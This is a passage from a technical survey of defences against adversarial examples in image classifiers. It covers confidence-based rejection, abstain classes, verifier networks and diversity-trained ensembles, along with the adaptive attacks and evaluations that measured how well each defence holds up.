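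Confidence is more useful on a network with adversarial training. In tests by Pang and colleagues, such a network classified 53.6% of attacked images correctly, and rejecting the least confident predictions raised accuracy on the rest to 57.2%. By arithmetic, though, the threshold removed fewer than one in five wrong answers.

These figures also led Pang and colleagues to aim at rejecting wrong answers, whether or not an attack caused them, instead of all attacked images. A robust network classifies more than half of the attacked images correctly, so a detector that flagged every one would throw away many right answers.

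### Rectified confidence

The method starts from true-class confidence, the probability the network gives to the correct class, whether or not it predicts that class. Nobody can compute this score in practice, because doing so requires knowing the correct class. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.7. If the prediction is right, the true-class confidence is also 0.7. If it is wrong, the other classes share the remaining 0.3, so the true class has at most 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 on true-class confidence therefore separates correct predictions from wrong ones whenever the top class has more than 0.5. If the top class has less than 0.5, even a correct prediction falls below the threshold.

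When computed with the true labels, this score raised the robust network's accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 88.8%, again with at most 5% of correct predictions rejected. That accuracy is an upper bound, since anyone who knows the true class can already tell whether a prediction is right. The hard part is estimating the score without the label.

Pang and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the ordinary confidence by a learned correction *A*, which lies between 0 and 1:

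rectified confidence = confidence × A(x)

The ideal correction is the true-class confidence divided by the ordinary confidence, so it equals 1 when the prediction is right. If an attack raises the confidence for "truck" to 0.7 and leaves 0.2 for "horse", the correct class, the ideal correction is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, and the rectified confidence is 0.2. A large gap between the ordinary and rectified confidences is therefore a sign that the prediction is wrong.

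The correction comes from a small two-layer network that takes the classifier's final features as input. It learns alongside the classifier during adversarial training, when the labels are available. For each attacked image, the training program computes the true-class confidence *T* and the rectified confidence *R*, and adds to the usual loss the term

−T · log R − (1 − T) · log(1 − R)

which is smallest when *R* equals *T*. The program treats *T* as a fixed target here, so that this term does not pull the classifier away from its own task. The extra network adds about 1% to the size of the model and to the training time.

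### The theorem and its error term

A learned correction will not be perfect, so Pang and colleagues limit its error on an image using a number ξ between 0 and 1. The correction must either differ from the ideal by at most ξ/2 or satisfy a limit on the ratio of the two. Their theorem shows that if the correction meets either limit and the confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above 0.5 for a correct prediction and below 0.5 for a wrong one.

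To prove this, let *c* be the confidence. If the prediction is right, the ideal correction is 1, so the learned correction is at least 1 − ξ/2 and the rectified confidence is at least c(1 − ξ/2). The condition on *c* makes this more than 0.5. If the prediction is wrong, the true class has probability at most 1 − c, and the error in the learned correction adds at most cξ/2. The rectified confidence is then at most 1 − c(1 − ξ/2), which is below 0.5 because c(1 − ξ/2) is above 0.5.

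With ξ = 0.5, for example, the confidence must exceed 0.667, so an image with a confidence of 0.7 qualifies. Its rectified confidence is at least 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 if the prediction is right and at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475 if it is wrong. With ξ = 0.6, the confidence must exceed 0.714, so the image no longer qualifies. Its rectified confidence could then be as low as 0.49 for a right prediction and as high as 0.51 for a wrong one, so the threshold could reject a right prediction or accept a wrong one.

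The theorem does not show that the correction is accurate on attacked images. Nobody can check ξ when the system is in use, because that requires the true label. An attacker can look for an image on which the classifier is wrong and the correction is too high, which violates the theorem's condition. Pang and colleagues write that the property stops an attacker from producing both a wrong label and a misleading rectified confidence, but this holds only where the correction stays accurate.

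They do offer a reason to think the correction is learnable. Getting ξ down to 0.1 is like sorting images into 2/0.1 = 20 bins, a task they place between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in difficulty, so they expect 70% to 90% of test images to meet that standard. The comparison is rough, and it covers only accuracy on the given images. For accuracy under every perturbation within the budget, they suggest the success rates of certified defences as a guide, and those are far lower. In their own experiment, only about half of the adversarial examples met the theorem's conditions.

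### How much the correction adds

The main experiments used rectified confidence alone, without the separate threshold on ordinary confidence that the theorem needs, partly because the share of rejected images is hard to control with two thresholds. The gains were small. On CIFAR-10, under a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy on the accepted images was 57.3% with ordinary confidence and 58.2% with rectified confidence at 8/255, and 34.8% and 35.3% at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, under a ten-step attack at 8/255, rectified confidence reached 35.5% and the best rival method 34.6%. The lead was larger on clean images, at 64.4% against 61.4%. The learned correction gained about one point under attack, while a correction using the true labels would have gained about 30.

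The results were far better under AutoAttack, but the test was also easier. Rejection raised accuracy from 48.6% to 84.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.2% to 71.0% on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to find an adversarial example, so the correctly classified images in this test were clean and the misclassified ones were attacked, which made them easier to tell apart. The attack was also not optimised to raise the rectified confidence.

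Pang and colleagues designed adaptive attacks using five losses that combined fooling the classifier with evading the rejector. Each attack ran for 500 steps with ten random starts, and rectified confidence still outperformed the rival methods. They also measured the smallest perturbation needed. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier took a change of 15/255, and fooling both took 39/255. On CIFAR-100, the changes were 9/255 and 29/255. However, an adversarial image counted as evading the rejector only if its rectified confidence was above the median for the training images. A system with that threshold would refuse half of those images, so an attacker facing a lower, more realistic threshold would need a smaller change.

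### Counting refusals

Comparing these systems is difficult because a refusal is neither a right answer nor a wrong one. Suppose an attack on 100 images leaves 50 with the right label, 30 with a wrong label and 20 refused. Accuracy on the accepted images is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Over all 100 images, the score is 70% if refusals count as successes and 50% if they count as failures.

The second of these scores corresponds to robust accuracy with detection, which uses the same definition of success as Tramèr's theorem. Under this definition, refusing a clean image is an error, but refusing a perturbed one is not, however small the perturbation. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that refusals often cause problems. If a self-driving car refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in, which may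 be what the attacker wants.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, one of the tested systems, teaches a network to be less confident on perturbed images so that a threshold will reject them. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% and rejected only 1.8% of clean images. But an attacker could cause a refusal on 99.3% of the test images with a change of 0.02 or less, a weakness that robust accuracy with detection does not measure.

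Chen and colleagues therefore propose a curve instead of a single number. For each fraction α between 0 and 1, they count a refusal as an error if the perturbation is no larger than α times the budget. Only refusals of clean images count as errors at α = 0, which gives robust accuracy with detection, while every refusal counts at α = 1, which gives ordinary robust accuracy. A user who can specify how the penalty for a refusal falls as the perturbation grows can combine the points on the curve into one figure, the total robust loss. If the penalty falls linearly from 1 at no perturbation to 0 at the full budget, this loss is the average error along the curve.

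### Rectified confidence under a stronger attack

Chen and colleagues also attacked rectified confidence. For each wrong class *j*, their attack maximises log[A(x) · p_j(x)], where p_j is the probability of that class. This raises both p_j and the correction, A(x), and the attack keeps the best result across all wrong classes. They ran it for 200 steps with several step sizes and random starts, alongside AutoAttack, and used matching attacks on the other systems. The thresholds rejected 5% of correctly classified clean images in a validation set. They rejected a higher share of all clean images because they also removed many misclassified ones.

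| System on CIFAR-10 | Clean images rejected | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Same, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Plain confidence | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| One abstain class | 2.1% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Consistency check | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% |

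Rectified confidence did slightly worse than plain confidence at 8/255 and slightly better at 16/255. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so both gaps are too small to show which method is better. The test provides no evidence that the learned correction helps once an attacker targets it. At 8/255, both methods improved on the network without rejection by only one to two points, while rejecting about one clean image in eight.

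The score again depended heavily on the choice of attack. Confidence-calibrated training scored 43.7% at 8/255 and 38.2% at 16/255 against the attack its designers had used, but 27.7% and 8.8% against the attack by Chen and colleagues.

Their own method, the consistency check, uses an adversarially trained network. It runs a ten-step PGD attack on every incoming image, within a radius of about 1.4/255, and rejects the image if the attack changes the label. This is a practical version of the detector in the reverse direction of Tramèr's theorem, with PGD in place of an exhaustive search. An attacker has to find an image whose wrong label survives further small changes, which uses up part of the perturbation budget. The system scored 60.7% against AutoAttack alone and about 57% against attacks designed for the system. When every rejection counted as an error, it scored about 44%, below the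 47.6% of the same network without rejection. The check also needs ten extra forward and backward passes for each image.

### Abstain classes

A network can also learn to reject images directly, through an extra "abstain" output class. Sheikholeslami and colleagues published the original version in 2021. Its training loss has three parts. The first two reward correct labels, one on clean images and the other on attacked images. The third is the smaller of two losses on an attacked image, one for the correct class and one for the abstain class, so either output can keep it low.

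The aim was a certified defence. An image is safe from a wrong class *k* if, for every perturbation within the budget, either the correct class or the abstain class has a higher logit than *k*. To prove this, the method starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take and calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer. Each layer makes the ranges wider than necessary, so the proof fails for some safe images.

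*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) uses several abstain classes, since one may not cover every kind of adversarial example. In principle, a network with one abstain class and an additional layer can do the same, but the additional layer makes the ranges looser. In a small demonstration with 400 points, the proof failed for 13 points with two abstain classes and for 21 with one abstain class and an additional layer. Training tended to send all the adversarial examples to a few of the abstain classes, so the method also needed an extra term in the loss to spread them out. With this term, certified robust accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST compared with a single abstain class.

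These guarantees hold against every attacker within the budget, including one who knows about the abstain classes. None of the other results in this section has such a guarantee. An abstain class did not improve robustness in the test by Chen and colleagues, who trained it against PGD instead of certified bounds. Their network scored 46.7%, slightly less than one without the option to refuse. Its score stayed the same when refusals of perturbed images counted as errors, which suggests that it hardly used the abstain class.

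### A second network that checks the prediction

*Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, uses a separate network, the verifier, to produce the second score. The original classifier is unchanged and makes the prediction. The verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier, gives a probability for the predicted class, and the system rejects the image if that probability is too low. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images. If the classifier gives "truck" 0.99 and the verifier gives it 0.05, the system will probably reject the image.

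The verifier learns from attacks on both networks. Each training attack pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong class and the verifier away from the correct one. It also pushes the classifier's internal activations towards those of clean images from the wrong class. For this, Vashagh and Razavi-Far record a "signature" for each class, consisting of at most 256 activations that best separate its genuine members from adversarial examples aimed at it. They then train the verifier to label the attacked images correctly, and discard the signatures before the system is used.

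On CIFAR-10, the system rejected 5.6% of clean images. When the attacker targeted both networks with PGD at 8/255, 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, compared with more than 99% when rejection relied on plain confidence. Two other attacks within the same budget gave almost the same results. The improvement came from training against attacks on the verifier. In a separate comparison, leaving it out raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images but weakened detection, since only 51% of attacks got through without them.

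Nearly every attack on the classifier succeeded, so the system relies on the verifier to catch them. The classifier is right on about 93% of clean images and the verifier catches about 43% of attacks, so the system withstands attack on at most about 40% of test images. That is below the 47.6% for the small adversarially trained network in the table above, although this classifier keeps its high accuracy on clean images.

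With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, 95.6% of successful attacks were not rejected on CIFAR-10, compared with only 37.6% on STL-10, which has larger images. Much of this difference is probably because the same budget allows more change per pixel in a smaller image. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of only 1.7, so the ℓ2 attacker could alter the image far more than the attacks used to train the verifier. The same change to a full-size STL-10 image gives a distance of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight.

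### Comparing an image with many text descriptions

A month earlier, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) replaced the second confidence score with a larger set of measurements. Like VoteAlign, its detector protects CLIP-style models. An attack on such a model changes how well the image matches the class names. The detector measures how well the image matches 70 other descriptions, covering animals, vehicles, food, scenes and similar categories.

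The detector condenses these matches into 43 numbers that measure how strongly the image matches each category, whether related descriptions get similar scores, how far the scores lie from those of clean images, and how much those scores change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small network combines the numbers into one score. Because the model processes the original and three altered copies, the detector takes about 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 6 for confidence alone.

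The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 97.7% and 99.95% against attacks that ignored it, compared with 66% to 96% for plain confidence on the same models and attacks. When the attacks targeted the detector, its AUROC fell to 82.4% for PGD, 78.6% for an attack that looks for small changes, and 76.9% for one that bends the image instead of altering its brightness. Four detectors based on distances between image features averaged between 66% and 69% under the same conditions.

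These adaptive results are hard to interpret because Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how the attacks balanced fooling the model against evading the detector, and do not report how many attacks got through at a fixed false-alarm rate. A detector with an AUROC near 80% can still miss most attacks. Their verifier had an AUROC of 79.1% under PGD on CIFAR-10, but it caught only 39% of the attacks at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images.

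## Training an ensemble so that attacks do not transfer between its members

An ensemble adds little protection if the same adversarial images fool most of its members, and separately trained networks often share such weaknesses. Since 2019, several research groups have therefore trained the members together, adding a loss term that favours differences between them. This reduces transfer between them, but an attacker who can see the whole ensemble can target all its members directly, without relying on transfer.

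### Why similar gradients cause transfer

A small change δ to an image changes a network's loss by approximately ∇L · δ. The dot means that each entry of the gradient is multiplied by the change to the same pixel value, and the results are added up. A one-step attack on network 1 uses δ = ε · sign(∇L₁), so it changes the loss of network 2 by about

ε · ∇L₂ · sign(∇L₁)

If the two gradients mostly agree in sign, this sum is positive and the attack raises both losses. If they disagree, the terms cancel or the sum turns negative, and the attack does not transfer.

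In an example with two pixel values, a budget of 1, and gradients ∇L₁ = (3, 1) and ∇L₂ = (1, −2), the attack on network 1 is the step (1, 1). It raises the loss of network 1 by 3 + 1 = 4 and changes the loss of network 2 by 1 − 2 = −1, so network 2 becomes slightly more confident in the right answer. If the attacker instead targets the sum of the two losses, the gradient is (4, −1) and the step is (1, −1). This raises the loss of network 1 by 3 − 1 = 2 and that of network 2 by 1 + 2 = 3. A step of the same size therefore harms both networks, even though the attack on network 1 did not transfer to network 2.

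The usual measure of how similar two gradients are is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the example it is 0.14, so the gradients are already nearly at right angles. With two networks, a defender could in principle reduce the cosine to −1, and then any small step that raised one loss would lower the other. With more networks, the average cosine between pairs can't get that low. If *N* gradients have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine of *c*, the squared length of their sum is N + N(N − 1)c. This can't be negative, so *c* is at least −1/(N − 1), which is −0.5 for three networks and −0.14 for eight.

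Loss gradients at right angles to each other are roughly the best a large ensemble can achieve, and they make an attack harder without preventing it. The sum of *N* such unit gradients has length √N, and a step along it raises each member's loss by 1/√N as much as a step of the same ℓ2 length aimed at that member alone. To do the same damage to every member, the attacker needs √N times the distance, which is 1.7 times for three networks and 2.8 times for eight. This estimate is rough because it treats the loss as linear, and it favours the defender by assuming that the attacker has to fool every member, which isn't necessary.

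### Five ways to make the members differ

The best-known method works on the members' outputs. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted the networks to agree on the correct class but disagree about which wrong class comes next. An attack that pushes one network from "horse" to "deer" might then push another from "horse" to "truck", and the wrong votes would be split. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), removes the correct class from each member's probabilities, rescales the remaining numbers to length 1 and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix *M*. The diversity of the ensemble is

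ED = det(MᵀM)

which is the squared volume that the columns span. It is 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if two of them are the same. With two networks it equals one minus the squared cosine between the columns. If one network gives deer and truck probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.36.

Training minimises the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses minus

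α · H + β · log(ED)

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how evenly it is spread over the classes. The entropy term looks like an afterthought, but Pang and colleagues proved that the method does nothing without it. With α at zero, the best solution is for every network to give the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves nothing to diversify. The weakness of the method is that it controls the members' outputs on the training images and only indirectly how those outputs change when an attacker alters the pixels.

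Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients themselves. Their gradient alignment loss, GAL, is

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇L_a, ∇L_b) )

with the sum running over all pairs of members *a* and *b*. This is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine in the ensemble, so training puts most pressure on the most similar pair. The program adds λ · GAL to the average cross-entropy loss, and a larger λ buys more diversity at the cost of clean accuracy. One practical obstacle was that the standard activation function sets negative values to zero, which leaves many zeros in the gradient and little for the training to adjust. They replaced it with a version that lets a small fraction of each negative value through.

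In *PARL*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to the networks' hidden layers. For each layer, they added up the outputs and took the gradient of the total with respect to the image. The penalty for a pair of networks was the cosine between their gradients, summed over layers and averaged over the training images. They applied the penalty to the first seven convolutional layers. With only three layers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 92.5% instead of 91.1%, but transferred attacks succeeded more often.

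*DVERGE* (2020) trains each member on the weaknesses of the others. Take a photograph of a deer, x_s, and a photograph of a truck, *x*. The method alters the deer slightly until some layer of network *j* responds to it much as it does to the truck. A person still sees a deer. Network *i* then has to label this altered image "deer". In the simplified form that *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives, network *i* minimises the average over images and layers of

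Σ_(j≠i) CE( f_i(x̃_j), y_s )

where x̃_j is the image altered to mislead network *j*, y_s is the label "deer" and CE is the cross-entropy. This is close to adversarial training, except that the adversarial examples come from the other members.

The fifth method, TRS, starts from a gap in the reasoning about gradients. Two gradients can be at right angles on the original image and line up a short distance away, and a multi-step attack recomputes them at every step. As *LOTOS* (2024) explains, TRS therefore tries to keep the gradients from changing quickly as well as to misalign them. If β is the fastest rate at which the gradient of network 2 can change, then

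L₂(x + δ) ≤ L₂(x) + ∇L₂ · δ + (β/2) · ‖δ‖²

The middle term comes from the derivation above, and gradient misalignment keeps it small. The last term is an upper bound on what the curvature of the loss can add. When β is large, the last term can be much larger than the middle one, and diverse gradients on the original image then give very little assurance that attacks will not transfer.

### What the methods achieved in their own tests

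Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only a black-box attacker, who knew the architecture and training data and trained a separate ensemble of five networks as a surrogate. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), a multi-step attack cut an ordinary ensemble's accuracy from 88.9% to 10.2%. An ensemble trained for gradient diversity with gradient alignment loss (GAL) fell from 84.0% to 50.0%. With three times the budget, the ordinary ensemble's accuracy was 6.3% and the GAL ensemble's was 11.7%. An older defence, which trains on adversarial examples made from other networks, did better than GAL at the smaller budget, with 66.5%. Combining the two defences gave 74.1%, so gradient diversity provided some benefit beyond training on adversarial examples.

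Alam and colleagues compared four of the methods under the same transferred attacks, with three networks in each ensemble and a perturbation budget of 0.07, or about 18/255. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under PGD.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.11% | 1.57% |
| ADP | 92.99% | 3.08% |
| GAL | 91.22% | 7.64% |
| DVERGE | 91.73% | 9.68% |
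| PARL | 91.09% | 15.65% |

The ranking fits the theory, since the methods that act on gradients or on actual attacks do better than the one that acts on outputs. But PARL, which came first, was tested by its own inventors, and even it fails on more than four images in five at this large budget. Against white-box attacks, it was only marginally better than its rivals. Alam and colleagues call its white-box robustness "still quite low" and say they expected this, because the method spreads an ensemble's vulnerability around without removing it.

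*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) rated ensembles by how misaligned their members' gradients were and reported that those with higher ratings were harder to fool. ADP's strongest ensemble reportedly had a white-box robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), with almost no loss of clean accuracy and no adversarial training. If that figure had been right, ADP would have been a less compute-intensive alternative to adversarial training for small perturbations.

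### Breaking ADP with a longer attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed two oddities in the ADP results that suggested the attacks had stopped too early. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%), which they thought unlikely. PGD was also often less effective than the same attack without the random start, although a random start usually helps. The original test used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so an attack could reach the edge of the budget only if it never changed direction.

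They took the released ensemble and improved the attack one setting at a time.

| Attack on ADP, budget 0.01 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Besides PGD, Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. It works where PGD stalls near the original image. None of their attacks was specific to ensembles, and they treated ADP as one large network. Better PGD settings alone removed about four fifths of the claimed robustness.

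The same study broke two ensembles that get their diversity from another source. EMPIR combines three networks that store numbers at different precision: one at full precision, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2 bits for both. The final label is a majority vote. Rounding to so few bits destroys the gradient, but the EMPIR code already contained a smooth approximation that gets around this. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result, which cut accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at 0.1, even though a budget more than three times as large should lower accuracy. An attacker has to fool only two networks to defeat a majority vote, so attacking the average wastes effort on the third.

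In the other ensemble, each network learns a different yes-or-no question about the classes, and the pattern of answers identifies the label, as in an error-correcting code. One network might separate {horse, truck} from the rest and another {horse, deer}, so their errors should differ. The reported accuracy was 57% at a perturbation size of 0.031. However, the code lost numerical precision when computing logarithms of probabilities, which spoiled the gradients. After Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps and ran the attack several times against each wrong class, accuracy fell below 5%.

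### An attack that reweights the members

None of these attacks used the structure of the ensemble. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, argued that standard attacks work poorly on ensembles for two reasons. First, when an ensemble averages probabilities, a member that gives the right answer a probability close to 1 has almost no gradient, because the softmax is flat there. Second, when training has made the members' gradients diverse, their average is small and can point in a poor direction for the attack.

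An attacker can often fool an ensemble that averages its members' predictions by fooling only a minority of them. Suppose that, for an image of a horse, three of eight networks give "truck" a probability of 99% and the other five give "horse" 55%. The average for "truck" is at least 37%, and for "horse" it is at most 35%, so the ensemble answers "truck" although most of its members are right. An attack that keeps trying to fool all eight therefore wastes part of its budget.

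MORA gives each member a weight that reflects how much progress on that member would move the ensemble's decision. Let *k* be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so that a model is wrong when *k* is negative. The weight of a member is the derivative of the ensemble's *k* with respect to the member's own. For an ensemble of *M* networks that averages probabilities, this comes to

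w = s_r · (1 + s_y − s_r) / M

where s_y is the member's probability for the correct class and s_r its highest probability for a wrong one. If the member is already wrong, its weight is zero. A network that gives the correct class 99% and the runner-up 1% has a weight of 0.0198/M. One that gives them 50% and 40% has a weight of 0.44/M, about 22 times as much. The attack concentrates on members that are close to changing their minds and stops working on each one as soon as it has. It applies the weights to the members' logits, adds the output of the whole ensemble and rescales both, which also gets around the flat parts of the softmax.

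Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of small networks (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. The "earlier figure" is the accuracy that previous evaluations reported, except for TRS, which Yu and colleagues retrained because no trained models were available.

| Ensemble | Members | Clean accuracy | Earlier figure | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.88% | 29.12% | 0.98% | 0.34% |
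| ADP | 8 | 93.48% | 20.20% | 3.94% | 1.32% |
| GAL | 3 | 89.41% | 19.48% | 0.85% | 0.51% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.45% | 56.31% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| TRS | 3 | 70.02% | 19.71% | 8.46% | 7.60% |
| TRS | 8 | 73.01% | 23.64% | 16.51% | 15.64% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.99% | 47.42% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.65% | 59.63% | 56.71% | 55.57% |

Every earlier figure was too high, but by very different amounts. ADP has almost no robustness. GAL with eight members lost half of its reported accuracy under MORA. AutoAttack measured a loss ten points smaller, even though it took more than three times as many steps. Leaderboards may therefore overstate the robustness of ordinary ensembles, which they accept and test with AutoAttack by default. TRS scores poorly here partly because its clean accuracy is low, and a retrained copy may perform worse than the original.

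DVERGE with eight members was the exception, losing only four points, and more than half of its answers stayed correct under the strongest attack. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its resemblance to adversarial training, which also explains why training it takes about five times as much computation as training ADP. But when they doubled the perturbation budget to 0.02 (about 5/255), its accuracy fell to 16.9%, compared with 3.0% for GAL with eight members and zero for ADP.

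An ensemble's robustness also depends on how it combines its members' outputs. The results reported for all of these methods used averaged probabilities. Summing the logits instead raised the eight-member DVERGE ensemble's accuracy under MORA from 55.6% to 60.5%. Earlier figures for ensembles that sum logits were also generally closer to the truth, because no softmax flattens each member's gradient. Majority voting did worse, at 46.1%, which is surprising because an attacker has to fool half of the members to win a vote but fewer to shift an average.

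### Adding adversarial training to the ensemble

Diversity can be combined with adversarial training in two ways. The training program can generate adversarial images against each member separately and train that member on them, or it can generate them against the ensemble's averaged output and train every member on the same images. The second method prepares the ensemble for the attack it will face, which targets all the members together.

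Three adversarially trained networks take about three times as much computation to train and run as one. A defender could use the same computation for a single larger network, which would also be more robust than one of the smaller ones. The fair comparison is therefore between the ensemble and that larger network, and the ensemble is worth having only if it performs better.

*Strength in Numbers* (2018) addresses this most directly and is among the oldest work on it. In it, Edward Grefenstette and colleagues studied how robustness grows with the computation a defender uses. According to Alam and colleagues' summary, two networks adversarially trained as one ensemble were more robust than either a single adversarially trained network or two networks trained separately and then combined. Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that training an ensemble of small networks in this way made better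 use of a given amount of computation than training one larger network. This is evidence for ensembles, but it predates AutoAttack, MORA and the large networks and synthetic datasets behind today's best single models.

Yu and colleagues later attacked DVERGE ensembles with adversarial training added, at a perturbation budget of 0.03, and found that larger ensembles were less robust. Robust accuracy fell from 42.7% with three members to 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. Clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7%, so the larger ensembles may simply trade some robustness for accuracy. Even so, a method that needs the extra computation of eight networks should improve both. DVERGE's diversity also added little here beyond what ordinary training with good settings might achieve. The earlier reported figures were only one to three points too high, as one would expect when adversarial training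 supplies most of the robustness.

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, by Yian Deng and Tingting Mu, proposed iGAT, a method for improving existing ensembles such as ADP and DVERGE. iGAT attacks the whole ensemble and divides the resulting images among the members, instead of training every member on all of them. It also adds a loss term to reduce the members' worst errors. The natural comparison is between the same ensemble with and without iGAT. An improvement in this comparison shows that the members can divide the work better, but not that an ensemble is a better use of resources than a single network.

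Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, reported the largest gains, with a method called collaborative ensemble adversarial training, or CEAT. It rests on the observation that when two of three networks disagree about an image, the third has the casting vote. Network *a* should therefore work hardest on images that divide networks *b* and *c*. Its loss on an image *x* and the attacked version *x̃* is

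CE(x̃) + λ · e^(λD) · |f_a(x) − y|² + μ · e^(μD̃) · |f_a(x̃) − f_a(x)|²

Here *D* is the gap between the probabilities that *b* and *c* give to the correct class on the clean image, and *D̃* is the same gap on the attacked image. The second term keeps clean predictions accurate, and the third keeps the attacked prediction close to the clean one. With μ at 5, if *b* gives the correct class 90% and *c* gives it 10%, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. If they give it 60% and 50%, the factor is about 1.6.

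On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, a CEAT ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks had a clean accuracy of 85.7% and a robust accuracy of 51.8% under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained versions of the older methods had robust accuracies of 44.3% (DVERGE), 39.1% (TRS), 36.1% (ADP) and 34.7% (GAL). Adding a fourth network raised CEAT's robust accuracy to about 53%.

Most of this lead comes from the underlying training method rather than the collaboration. Li and colleagues also trained the ensemble without their new terms, using only adversarial training against the averaged output and a separate optimiser for each network. Under a 20-step PGD attack, that plain version scored 56.4%, and the new terms raised the score by about three points to 59.3%. The diversity methods ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE scored between 42.6% and 48.7%. This fits the findings of Grefenstette and colleagues,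 and it suggests that ADP and GAL do little for an ensemble that already trains against the joint attack, and may even hinder it.

Even the three points may be an overestimate. Li and colleagues gave no AutoAttack scores for the plain version. The full method's accuracy was 7.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a much larger gap than plain adversarial training usually shows. They also noted that raising μ further improved results against weak attacks but slightly worsened them against strong ones. This pattern is a mild sign of gradient masking. They did not use MORA or include a single adversarially trained network that required the same total computation. The best single networks on the leaderboard score more than 20 points higher, but they are far larger and were trained on far more data, so that gap does not show whether an ensemble or a single network is better for the same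 computation.

### Ensembles that still avoid adversarial training

Some researchers continue to look for robustness with less computation than adversarial training requires. One older method, joint gradient phase and magnitude regularisation (GPMR), which Dabouei and colleagues published in 2020, spreads the members' gradients in different directions and makes them equal in length. Equal lengths prevent a member with a much longer gradient from dominating the average, which would in effect leave the attacker facing one network.

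*E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) retested GPMR alongside ADP, GAL and the new method it proposes. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), ten steps of PGD fooled all three older ensembles on every image they had classified correctly. GPMR also had the lowest clean accuracy, at 78.9%. The budget is three times the usual 8/255, so these failures are weak evidence of how the methods compare at the usual budget.

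E-SMAD uses distillation, in which "student" networks learn to match the probabilities of a "teacher". Those probabilities depend on a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 20, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give nearly even probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31%. E-SMAD uses a different temperature for each class. It always gives the correct class the lowest temperature and assigns the rest to the other classes in a different random order for each student. The three students therefore learn slightly different relations between the wrong classes, an aim similar to ADP's. The system then averages their logits. The students can be trained one at a time, which saves memory.

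With temperatures from 20 to 29, the ensemble had a clean accuracy of 91.8% on CIFAR-10. PGD fooled it on 88.7% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 100% for the older methods. Without a random start, but with the same budget, step size and number of steps, PGD succeeded on only 40.5%, which Naseem and colleagues count as a strong result. Because the random start more than doubled the success rate, it is likely that the gradient on the original image is misleading and that the lower figure reflects gradient masking. High temperatures may be the cause, since they tend to make students produce very large logits, which saturate the softmax at its normal temperature.

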